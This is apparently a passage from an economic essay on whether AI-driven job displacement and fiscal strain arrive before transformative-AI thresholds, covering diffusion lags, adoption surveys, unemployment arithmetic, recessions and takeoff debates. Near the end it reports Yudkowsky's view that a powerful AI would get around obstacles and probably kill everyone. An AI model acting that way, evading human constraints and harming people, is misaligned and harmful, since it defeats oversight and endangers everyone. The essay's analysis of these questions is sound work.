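Suppose strain starts when firms use AI for a fifth of tasks (*x* = 0.2), and there is a five-year lag between AI being able to do a task and firms using it for that task. If AI takes ten years to reach full capability, strain starts in year 7, which leaves three years of warning. If it takes five years, firms begin using AI for the first tasks in year 5, when AI becomes able to do the last ones, and strain starts in year 6, a year after full capability.

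| Diffusion lag | Warning if *T* = 5 | Warning if *T* = 10 | Warning if *T* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 7 years | 15 years |
| 5 years | −1 year | 3 years | 11 years |
| 20 years | −16 years | −12 years | −4 years |

For a given *T*, slower diffusion means less warning before the all-tasks threshold, though people who expect slow diffusion often find the subject less alarming.

The result depends heavily on *x*. One fifth is a guess at when particular occupations start to suffer. Average wages might hold up much longer, since in Korinek and Suh's worked example they peak at an automation share of about 0.82. With *x* = 0.82 and a five-year lag, strain comes before full capability only if full capability takes more than 28 years.

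The effect of the lag also depends on the choice of threshold, because economic growth can't jump until firms use the technology. If growth jumps when use reaches 0.8, the lag delays both events equally and doesn't change the time between them. Over ten years, with *x* = 0.2, the warning is then six years whether the lag is one year or twenty.

Real progress will not match the rule's assumptions, starting with the steady rise. Suppose the automation share stays at 0.15 for nine years and jumps to 1 in the tenth. With a five-year lag, strain then starts five years after the threshold, rather than three years before it as on the steady path. An early jump gives more warning: if the share jumps to 0.5 in the first year and rises slowly to 1 by the tenth, use reaches 0.5 in year 6, four years before the threshold.

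Lags also differ by sector, so a single national figure for *D* would describe neither programmers nor hospital staff. On the ten-year path, programmers with a one-year lag would feel the strain seven years before the threshold, while hospital staff with a twenty-year lag would feel it twelve years after.

The lag may also shrink over time, which could make the strain sudden even if capability rises smoothly. On the ten-year path with a five-year lag, firms use AI for 20% of tasks in year 7, when it can already do 70%. If the lag falls to one year by year 8, use jumps from 20% to 70% in one year. The longer the lag, the more tasks there are that AI can do but firms haven't yet handed over, and anything that shortens the lag leads firms to hand those tasks over quickly.

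### How many firms use AI

No survey measures *D* directly. The closest official series for the United States is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) documents two changes to the question, which until November 2025 asked about AI "in producing goods or services". In Willison's chart, the share of firms reporting AI use rises from 3–5% in late 2023 to 7–13% by September 2025, depending on firm size.

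The Bureau then asked about AI in "any of its business functions", which includes office work such as marketing and accounts. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026, though much of the increase probably comes from the new wording. On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

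The usable trend therefore covers less than eleven months. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census figures, gives 17.3% of all US employer businesses for the period ending 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for the one ending 4 October 2026, the last before the latest rewording. The two readings since then are 24.2% and 25.0%, the second for the period ending 1 November 2026. Use rose 7.3 points before the rewording. At that pace, half of US firms would be using AI at all in about three more years, although adoption rarely follows a straight line and this series has sped up since June.

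Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and actual use had matched that figure by the end of June, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20–23% expected to use it within six months, and the actual figure was slightly higher. Such plans could give a government about half a year's notice of wider use, though they don't show how deeply firms will use AI.

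Measured AI use depends heavily on whom a survey asks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, estimates that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. In November 2025, about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

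More than two thirds of the executives in that last survey used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. Use in the timing rule is a share of tasks, which is probably far below any of the headline adoption rates.

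Firms are also moving on to agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The shares are much lower within any one business function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, from a sample of 1,719 responses across 97 nations. Yet the financial value that companies get from AI only held steady in the same survey, according to FM magazine. This is consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but also with many agents not being worth their cost.

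### Coding activity and finished software

Generative AI has advanced furthest in software, so that field best shows what happens once use is heavy. Programmers first save sets of changes to the code (commits), then ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project (pull requests), and finally package a version for users (a release).

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

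The gains shrink at later stages because people still review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, which makes the two even stronger complements than Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. With this elasticity in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, making a stage that accounts for half of a product's value infinitely productive raises output by only about 26%.

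Users may be a further bottleneck. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 on the Apple and Chrome stores, and to a lesser extent on Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces in the study. The data don't show whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them.

The study by Demirer and colleagues is good evidence that counting AI-assisted activity overstates the change in what an industry produces. It covers public code and app stores but not the software that companies write for their own use. Demirer and colleagues also leave open whether later AI tools will take over reviewing and releasing software, which would remove the bottleneck they measured.

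In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company put no limit on spending on AI tools. He et al. analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers and found that the company reached the goal in the tenth month. Very little changed when the goal was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing with use, until it had roughly doubled after nine months.

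In one study, even a willing firm with an unlimited budget needed most of a year to get the full effect from AI tools already on sale. The researchers regard the gain as an upper bound for the industry, which suggests that most firms will see less. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain is not statistically significant. Better AI models also came out during the study, so nobody can tell how much of the growth in the effect came from practice.

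Meanwhile the company ran short of reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded mostly by using AI for reviews too. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers later undid changes at the same rate as before, which rules out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow build-up of defects.

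### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known argument for a long lag. Narayanan writes in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their essay, that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." "Normal" here means comparable to electricity, which they consider a very large change. They expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep improving fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor split the path from invention to impact into four stages: developers improve a model's capabilities, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only move so fast, and better models mainly speed up the first. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by the delay are well known.

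They also argue that the steps AI improves are seldom the bottlenecks, because earlier technology has already taken most of the easy gains in modern workplaces. Bottlenecks often persist because of regulation or other outside constraints. In law, they say, when one side works faster, the other responds with more work, and society gains little.

Radiology is often cited as evidence that AI changes workplaces slowly. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet employs 55% more radiologists than when Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training them. This only partly supports the case for slow change, because the clinic adopted the technology eagerly. Cheaper readings may have raised demand for scans, or reading scans may be too small a part of the job for automating it to reduce employment.

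Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that most evidence of rapid adoption measures only access. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day.

### How the lag could shrink

With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. This example also supports their critics, because use rose when the supplier changed a default, without users learning anything new.

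A lot of AI now reaches firms through software they already have. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 54% of the owners who used AI relied on features inside programs such as QuickBooks or Microsoft 365, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The supplier does the integration once for every customer, and the customer only has to accept an update. This should cut the lag for tasks that fit inside one program, like drafting an invoice. An update doesn't reorganise a business, though, and only 18% of the same owners used agents.

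The more radical reply is that AI agents may do the integration themselves. Factories had to wait for engineers to rewire them, but an agent can in principle write the link to an old database, clean up the records, test the result and draft instructions for staff. The software company's switch to automated review is a small example of AI relieving a bottleneck that AI had created. But people still decided to make that switch, and the company was unusually keen. A hospital that wanted to do the same with diagnoses would have to satisfy its regulator and its insurer.

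New firms could also shorten the lag, because they have nothing to reorganise. He and colleagues studied a company where adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code projects started since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer projects also used more modern programming tools, so their age may not fully explain the difference. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms. If this pattern holds across the economy, established firms could lose business to AI-based rivals before they finish reorganising, and their workers could lose jobs even though those firms barely use AI.

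Better agents would do much less to shorten delays caused by law and liability. They can prepare a medical device application overnight, but the regulator still sets its own timetable. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says he expects AI to keep improving very fast but to enter the economy "more slowly". Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves, but they think the obstacles outside the technology would remain even then.

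## How displaced jobs turn into unemployment and financial strain

When an insurer hands its claims to an AI system, the staff it no longer needs start looking for other work, and most of them eventually find some. The number of people out of work at any one time depends on how many lose their jobs each year and how long each of them searches, much more than on the total number displaced over the whole transition.

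### Displacement times duration

If ten people an hour walk into a clinic and each stays for half an hour, there are about five people in the clinic at any moment. The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the unemployment that automation adds:

added unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced per year × years each takes to find work

The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers. Spread evenly over ten years, that is 0.9% of workers a year. If each takes six months to find a new job, unemployment rises by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 percentage points, which would be hard to notice in the national figures. Faster displacement or longer job searches would increase this proportionally.

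| Time over which 9% of workers are displaced | Added unemployment, six-month search | Added unemployment, one-year search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.45 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 years | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 2 years | 2.25 points | 4.5 points |

US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to the Miami Herald, so the worst case in the table would roughly double it.

The two factors also tend to move together. When five times as many people look for similar jobs at once, they will take longer to find them, so compressing ten years of displacement into two could easily increase the added unemployment more than fivefold. If search time doubles, the added unemployment grows tenfold, from 0.45 to 4.5 percentage points.

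This approximation assumes a steady flow that has lasted long enough for unemployment to build up. If people find work at random, after a year on average, two years of displacement raise unemployment by about 3.9 points instead of 4.5. Search times also vary. Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later (NDTV Profit's *15 Million Jobs At Risk From AI*). In the ten-year case, an extra month of searching only increases the rise in unemployment from 0.45 points to 0.53. Long-term joblessness matters more for household finances, because savings run out.

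The formula also leaves out people who stop looking for work. Unemployment fell to 4.2% in June mostly because 507,000 people left the labour force. People who find a job at much lower pay don't count as unemployed either, though they have lost income.

### Where the 9% comes from

In a 2026 podcast transcript published by Goldman Sachs, the economist Joseph Briggs forecasts that around 9% of workers, or 15 million people, will have to change jobs over ten years. He expects most of them to find new positions, and unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any given year as long as the losses are spread out.

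Briggs assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15% and multiplies this by the historical ratio of job losses to productivity gains. The Miami Herald reports that each 1% gain was associated with about half a percentage point more job destruction over the following two years. A ratio of exactly 0.5 would give 7.5%, which is below Briggs's estimate, so the unrounded ratio is presumably nearer 0.6.

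An older Goldman Sachs rule provides a check on the six-month search. The bank estimates that each extra percentage point of productivity growth from technology temporarily raises unemployment by 0.3 points. A 15% gain over ten years is about 1.5 points a year, which again gives a 0.45-point rise in unemployment. The six-month figure is therefore consistent with the bank's other numbers, but this agreement isn't independent evidence for it.

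Goldman earlier estimated that AI would displace 6–7% of jobs and raise unemployment by 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or about a million people (Fortune (2026)). If those job losses were spread evenly over ten years and displaced workers took six months to find new jobs, unemployment would rise by only about 0.3 points. Goldman's economists presumably assumed longer job searches or less evenly spread losses.

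Goldman Sachs's displacement estimate rose from 6–7% to 9% because its method changed, not because it became more pessimistic about the technology. Its 15% productivity assumption stayed the same. The new method counts jobs destroyed over time, so it includes people who quickly find another job or give up looking (Infobae's *Goldman Sachs prevé que la IA desplace a uno de cada once* (2026)). The formula uses a flow of people, so this is the right kind of number for it.

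Briggs is relaxed about the total because the US labour market already destroys about 29 million jobs a year and creates about 30 million. Spread over ten years, the displacement would affect 1.5 million workers a year. That would raise job destruction by 5%, and he argues that a 5% rise in job creation would absorb these workers. If the same displacement took two years, it would affect 7.5 million workers a year, and job creation would have to rise by a quarter almost immediately. His conclusion depends on the ten-year timeline at least as much as on the 9% total.

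Some forecasts with smaller percentages imply worse outcomes. In the same podcast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects net job losses from AI of less than 2–4% over the next five years. Net losses already account for new jobs, so a 3% net loss would leave about 3% of workers without a job until the economy created more. That would be several times the 0.45 points the formula gives for Goldman's 9%.

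### Hiring falls before layoffs rise

An employer can shrink its workforce without firing anybody. Suppose a call centre has 200 staff, 50 of whom leave each year, and AI takes over enough of the calls that 150 people can handle the rest. The managers stop hiring for a year, and the 50 people they would have hired have to look for work elsewhere.

Normal turnover could hide a lot of displacement. US employers made 5.4 million hires in September 2026, an annual rate of about 65 million (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). On Goldman's ten-year path, employers could absorb all 1.5 million displaced workers a year by cutting hiring by just over 2%. Even the two-year path would require a cut of only about 12%. The real limit is tighter because a software company can't use turnover in restaurants to shrink its own workforce, so the most exposed occupations would run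 out of voluntary departures much sooner.

The loss falls first on people trying to get hired, such as graduates, parents returning to work and workers changing careers. Goldman's analysis of more than 800 occupations fits this pattern. In the United States, an extra 10 points of exposure to AI was associated with annual headcount growth about 0.1 points lower overall and more than 0.2 points lower among entry-level workers. In Australia, the entry-level figure was above 0.6 (Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed*). These are correlations, and higher interest rates in recent years could have slowed hiring in the same occupations.

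The formula counts a graduate who can't find a first job the same way as a worker who has lost one. But the graduate never appears in layoff statistics and usually can't claim unemployment insurance, which in the United States requires a work record. A government that watches layoffs or new benefit claims for early signs of strain would therefore notice it late. Briggs estimates that slower hiring could reduce employment by 3%, on top of the 9% displaced (Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

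Attrition also depends on people being willing to leave. In a recession, fewer workers resign just when employers want to cut costs, so employers have to lay people off to reduce their workforce.

### How recessions bunch job losses

Recessions can turn a gradual transition into a sudden one. Reorganising work lowers output at first, as in the productivity J-curve, and a firm loses less by doing it when it has few orders. A recession can also give managers a reason to make unpopular cuts they had been putting off. If this happens, the diffusion lag shrinks quickly as employers give AI many tasks it could already do.

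Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu made the best-known case for this pattern. They used US survey data to follow employment in routine occupations, such as clerical work and machine operation, where workers follow set procedures. About nine tenths of the job losses in these occupations since the mid-1980s came during recessions or within about a year of them. They also calculated that if routine jobs had recovered as they did after earlier recessions, the slow recoveries in total employment after 1991, 2001 and 2009 would largely disappear.

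Jaimovich and Siu count routine jobs lost for any reason, including foreign competition. AI Frontiers' policy commentary *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) makes the stronger claim that up to 90% of automation-related job losses come in the first year of recessions. If this claim comes from Jaimovich and Siu, it overstates their result.

Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn compared online job advertisements from 2007 with those from 2010 to 2015, across US metropolitan areas that the 2008 recession had hit to different degrees. In the harder-hit areas, the share of advertisements asking for a particular level of education or experience rose by about 5 percentage points more than elsewhere. The gap lasted to the end of 2015, when most local labour markets had recovered. Firms that raised their requirements also invested more in equipment, and the increase in requirements was strongest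 in routine office jobs. Hershbein and Kahn concluded that the recession had sped up a change in how firms worked.

Both studies face serious objections. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011 and found that, outside the United States, employment did not generally recover more slowly after recent recessions. Industries with more routine work didn't recover more slowly either. The pattern may be specific to the United States, where layoffs are easy. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan noted that many middle-skill jobs are in construction and manufacturing, which suffer in any recession. Alicia Sasser Modestino and colleagues found that employers lowered their requirements again as workers became scarcer, so some of the increase that Hershbein and Kahn measured was probably due to employers being choosier while workers were plentiful.

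In newer estimates, Briggs finds that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in expansions but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. He also studied 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, such as film projectionists and bank tellers. Their employment fell by an average of 25% in the five years after the decline began, and by an extra 4% for each point that national unemployment rose. A recession that raised unemployment by four points would therefore eliminate another 16% of jobs in such an occupation. Briggs chose these occupations because they were extreme cases, so their losses are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for office work.

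Suppose employers displace 9% of workers over ten years, but half of that happens in a single recession year. Then 4.5% of workers are displaced that year, the same annual rate as on the two-year path. If they take a year to find new jobs, the formula gives a rise in unemployment of up to 4.5 points by the end of the year, in addition to whatever the recession itself causes. An estimate based on the decade's average pace, 0.9% a year, would miss this increase.

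Goldman forecasts 2.4% growth and no recession in 2027. Its economists expect hiring and layoffs to stay low for one more year and AI displacement to have a larger effect after that, Lichtenberg reports. Briggs warned in October that a slowdown would speed up automation and that the resulting job losses would deepen the slowdown. On 12 November 2026, Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said the possibility that firms would lay people off in a recession and never rehire them "terrifies" him (IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*).

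These warnings rely on a handful of US recessions and much the same historical evidence, so they don't independently confirm one another. They still matter for the order of events because, if they are right, when the strain arrives depends partly on the business cycle, which has little to do with AI capability. A recession in 2028 could bring severe strain from systems far below any threshold for transformative AI, while a long expansion could delay the strain until after such a threshold is crossed.

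The AI industry could also cause the recession. In the same discussion, the economist Jared Bernstein thought an AI bubble probable. He put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and thought it needed $2–3 trillion to justify its investment. Furman replied that stock market crashes alone rarely cause recessions. But if a crash did cause one, it would probably cut investment in AI research and delay the thresholds, while employers automated faster with the systems they already had. The strain would then come first, and transformative AI would take longer to arrive.

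### When lost wages cost other people their jobs

Displaced workers spend less, so shops and restaurants sell less and may lay off staff too. But the wages a firm saves by replacing workers with machines go to somebody else, so total spending falls only if the new recipients spend less of that money than the workers did.

Suppose a firm replaces 100 people who each earn $50,000, and that workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn while the firm's owners spend 50 cents of each extra dollar of profit. The workers' spending falls by $4.5 million and the owners' rises by $2.5 million, so total spending falls by $2 million. If each dollar of lost sales leads to another 50 cents of lost spending, the total loss eventually reaches $4 million. At one job per $100,000 of sales, that loss eliminates 40 jobs beyond the 100 the firm automated. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a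 published estimate.

Small changes can remove the shortfall. If competition forces the firm to pass its savings on as lower prices, its customers have $5 million more to spend, and total demand doesn't fall if they spend 90 cents of each dollar, as the workers did. The shortfall also disappears if the government borrows money to pay unemployment benefits that replace half of the lost pay. The workers' spending then falls by only $2.25 million, which is less than the increase in the owners' spending.

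Owners can also support demand by investing their savings, for example in data centres, but Furman estimated that about 75% of data-centre investment goes on imports, so much of the benefit goes to other countries. Goldman estimates that rising AI share prices also added about 0.4 percentage points to US consumer spending growth over the past year (IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026)). This boost to spending would disappear in a crash, when displaced workers would need it most.

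A central bank can make up for weak demand by cutting interest rates, and Briggs expected that early job losses from AI might lead the Federal Reserve to do so (Goldman Sachs (2026)). Rate cuts work less well if rates are already near zero or inflation is high, and they usually take a year or more to have their full effect. That delay hardly matters if displacement takes a decade, but on the two-year path, most of the job losses would have happened before the cuts helped.

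Government spending can work faster if governments act. Paul Krugman, in the discussion with Furman and Bernstein, predicted that if the AI boom collapsed in the next two years, Congress and the White House would fail to agree on any stimulus. Furman thought Donald Trump might want to sign stimulus cheques, as he did during the pandemic. Benefits that rise automatically with unemployment don't depend on such an agreement.

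Korinek and Suh's basic model, in which nobody is unemployed, leaves out this demand feedback. The feedback would add to the strain their simulations show, and would add most in the sudden scenarios, where prices, investment and interest rates have the least time to adjust.

People also cut spending when they fear losing their jobs. If many people expect mass layoffs, demand could weaken before the layoffs happen, or even if they never do.

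### Taxes and public services

Most rich countries tax labour more heavily than capital, so moving income from workers to the owners of machines reduces tax revenue as a share of the economy. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect for the European Union using a model calibrated to data from 2023, when the effective tax rates were 37.0% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income. Each euro that moves from wages to capital income therefore costs governments about 17 cents.

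In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services such as health care and education. Output grows by about 12%, while workers' share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Each euro of income that shifts away from workers adds 17 cents to the government deficit before interest payments, which raises the deficit by 0.79 points of national output. Public services also become more expensive relative to other goods, because wages rise and the services need many workers, but this adds only 0.09 points, for a total increase of 0.87 points.

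Tax revenue still grows in this scenario, but more slowly than the economy. The deficit widens because Bastani and colleagues assume that people want more public services as they get richer, and that governments provide them. If governments instead kept services at today's level, the deficit would shrink by 1.54 points. Services could grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. The strain on public budgets therefore depends partly on how much of the growth governments choose to spend.

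The effect varies between countries, mostly because some have a larger gap between their tax rates than others. The deficit rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap is about 7 percentage points, and by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where it is 29.

Ownership of the machines matters even more. Many of the leading AI companies are outside the EU, so the income from automation may go abroad. If foreign investors own all the added capital and pay tax only in their own countries, the deficit rises by 2.9 points, whether or not public services grow with demand. If they pay tax where the machines operate, it rises by 0.8 points when services grow with demand and 0.2 points when they don't. A European government could therefore lose a lot of revenue when its own firms automate with foreign AI.

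Other parts of the budget could more than offset the extra pressure. Cash benefits, mostly pensions, are 17.6% of EU output. If governments raise them only in line with wages, their share of output would fall by about 1.5 percentage points in the main scenario, more than the 0.87-point increase in the deficit. Pensioners, like workers, would then receive a smaller share of a larger economy.

The model compares the economy before and after automation and assumes that every displaced worker has already found another job. It therefore leaves out the cost of unemployment during the transition, which depends more than any other cost on the pace of automation. The formula gives a rough estimate of that cost. Workers receive about 52% of output in the model, so an extra 2.25 percentage points of unemployment would reduce wages by about 1.2% of output. Governments would lose about 0.4% of output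 in tax on those wages and, if benefits replaced 60% of the lost pay, would spend another 0.7% on benefits. The total, 1.1% of output, is larger than the entire increase in the main scenario. Unlike the loss from taxing capital more lightly, though, it would end once people found work.

Bastani and colleagues present their scenarios as illustrations and don't forecast when they might happen. Based on past declines in labour's share of income, they estimate that a 5-point shift in private-sector tasks would take 25 to 50 years at the historical pace. AI could make the shift much faster, and governments would then have to reform taxes while paying for high unemployment.

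### Two earlier shocks

Rising imports from China after 1990 caused a labour-market shock that barely showed in US national statistics. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries competed with Chinese imports to those whose industries did not. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand, they used China's exports to other rich countries. Over a decade, an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. Local wages fell, and more people claimed disability and other benefits. Autor and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

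A later study with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price put the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is at most about 200,000 jobs a year, or 0.14% of US workers. If people take six months to find work, the formula gives less than 0.1 percentage points of extra unemployment. But Autor, Dorn and Hanson later found that employment in the worst-hit places was still lower in 2019, almost a decade after the import surge had levelled off. Few people moved away, and many did not find work within the year or so that the formula assumes.

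The total national loss is less certain than the local losses. Comparing places can't capture effects that reach the whole country, such as cheaper goods. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues also found that growth in service jobs made up for much of the loss, but mainly in places with more educated workers, which doesn't help a furniture town whose factory has closed.

In Goldman's ten-year path, AI displaces 1.5 million workers a year, more than seven times the yearly losses in the China estimate. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Goldman's includes people who quickly find new jobs. Office work is less concentrated in small towns than furniture making was, so AI job losses may be more evenly spread. But a city that depends on call centres or insurance offices could face the same problem as the furniture towns, even if national unemployment rose by only half a point.

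The second case concerns a single occupation, telephone operator. Operators connected calls by hand, and in the 1920s this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in over half of its network, one city at a time. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used the differences in timing to compare cities before and after the change. In the cities that switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by at least half, almost immediately.

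Young women who reached working age after their city automated its telephone exchanges were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been. More of them became typists and secretaries, or worked in restaurants and beauty salons. But women who were already operators were less likely to be working ten years later than similar women in cities that had not yet automated, according to Feigenbaum and Gross, who traced them from one census to the next. Those who had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

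The reverse happens when employers shrink their workforce by not hiring. In the 1920s and 1930s, young women who would once have become telephone operators could turn to other growing occupations, especially office work, the kind of work AI is now best at. If AI reduces entry-level hiring across many office occupations at once, today's graduates may have fewer alternatives than those women did.

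## How a threshold could arrive before the strain

The research department of an AI company may be the easiest office to automate. If AI systems took over its work first, and each generation then designed a better one, AI could become able to do nearly everything people do while insurers, hospitals and law firms still ran much as they do today. Unemployment would look ordinary until after the all-tasks threshold, so the warning time would be negative.

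### The argument, premise by premise

The argument begins with the claim that laboratories can automate AI research before most other work. Much of that research is programming, and a computer can often check within hours whether a change worked. The obstacles that slow an insurer's adoption of AI are also weaker in a laboratory. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, expects only short delays in adopting AI there, because AI research doesn't face customers and so attracts less regulation and backlash from people who distrust AI.

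Once research is automated, better AI does research faster, which produces better AI sooner, but each discovery also leaves harder ones behind. Progress speeds up by itself only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time, though most writers use the term for any very fast run of AI improving AI. A laboratory could automate all of its research without reaching either if good ideas became scarce quickly enough.

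The gains also have to reach other kinds of work. A system may become very good at improving training algorithms but remain poor at settling disputed claims or calming angry customers, in which case the all-tasks threshold is no closer.

Finally, AI has to improve faster than firms can adopt it. Suppose strain starts when firms use AI for a fifth of tasks. Under the timing rule for the diffusion lag, if AI goes from doing none of today's tasks to all of them in two years, the threshold comes first only when the lag is longer than about 19 months. If AI takes ten years to get there, the lag has to exceed eight years.

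The argument works for thresholds defined by what AI can do. But a threshold of 20–30% annual growth could hardly be reached while the economy still looked ordinary, because growth that fast requires firms to use AI on a huge scale.

### An older dispute about growth

AI safety researchers have argued about this order of events for years, mostly in terms of world output rather than jobs. They use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classed takeoffs by length, from minutes or days (fast) to decades or centuries (slow). In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested instead calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, so even Christiano's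 slow takeoff would bring far faster growth than the world economy has ever seen.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then. He thinks that before somebody builds an extremely powerful system, somebody will have built a slightly worse one worth nearly as much. Companies build AI to be useful, so its usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. If he is right, there will be years in which displacement can appear before powerful AGI does.

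Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment, rejects the claim that a slightly worse AI would be worth nearly as much. Chimpanzees share most of the biological equipment of humans but have had a tiny fraction of the effect on the world. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. Useful systems also face non-technical delays. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he noted, and the rest of the wait was bureaucracy. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend until some AI was powerful enough to get around the obstacles, and he thought that AI would probably kill everyone.

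Christiano argues that the chimpanzee example doesn't carry over to AI, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies do select AI for it. This is a fair reply, but it only removes a counterexample and doesn't show that usefulness will rise smoothly.

Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense might come with little warning. Suppose AI and people can replace each other perfectly, human output stays at 100, and AI's output triples every year.

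| Years before AI matches human output | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Total output rises by 98% over the four years before AI matches people, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a doubling. Output then doubles in a single year for the first time. Because the four-year doubling came first, this economy passes the test for a slow takeoff. Yet only three years before AI matched people, it was producing less than 4% as much as they were. If some human tasks remain bottlenecks, growth is slower and there is more warning.

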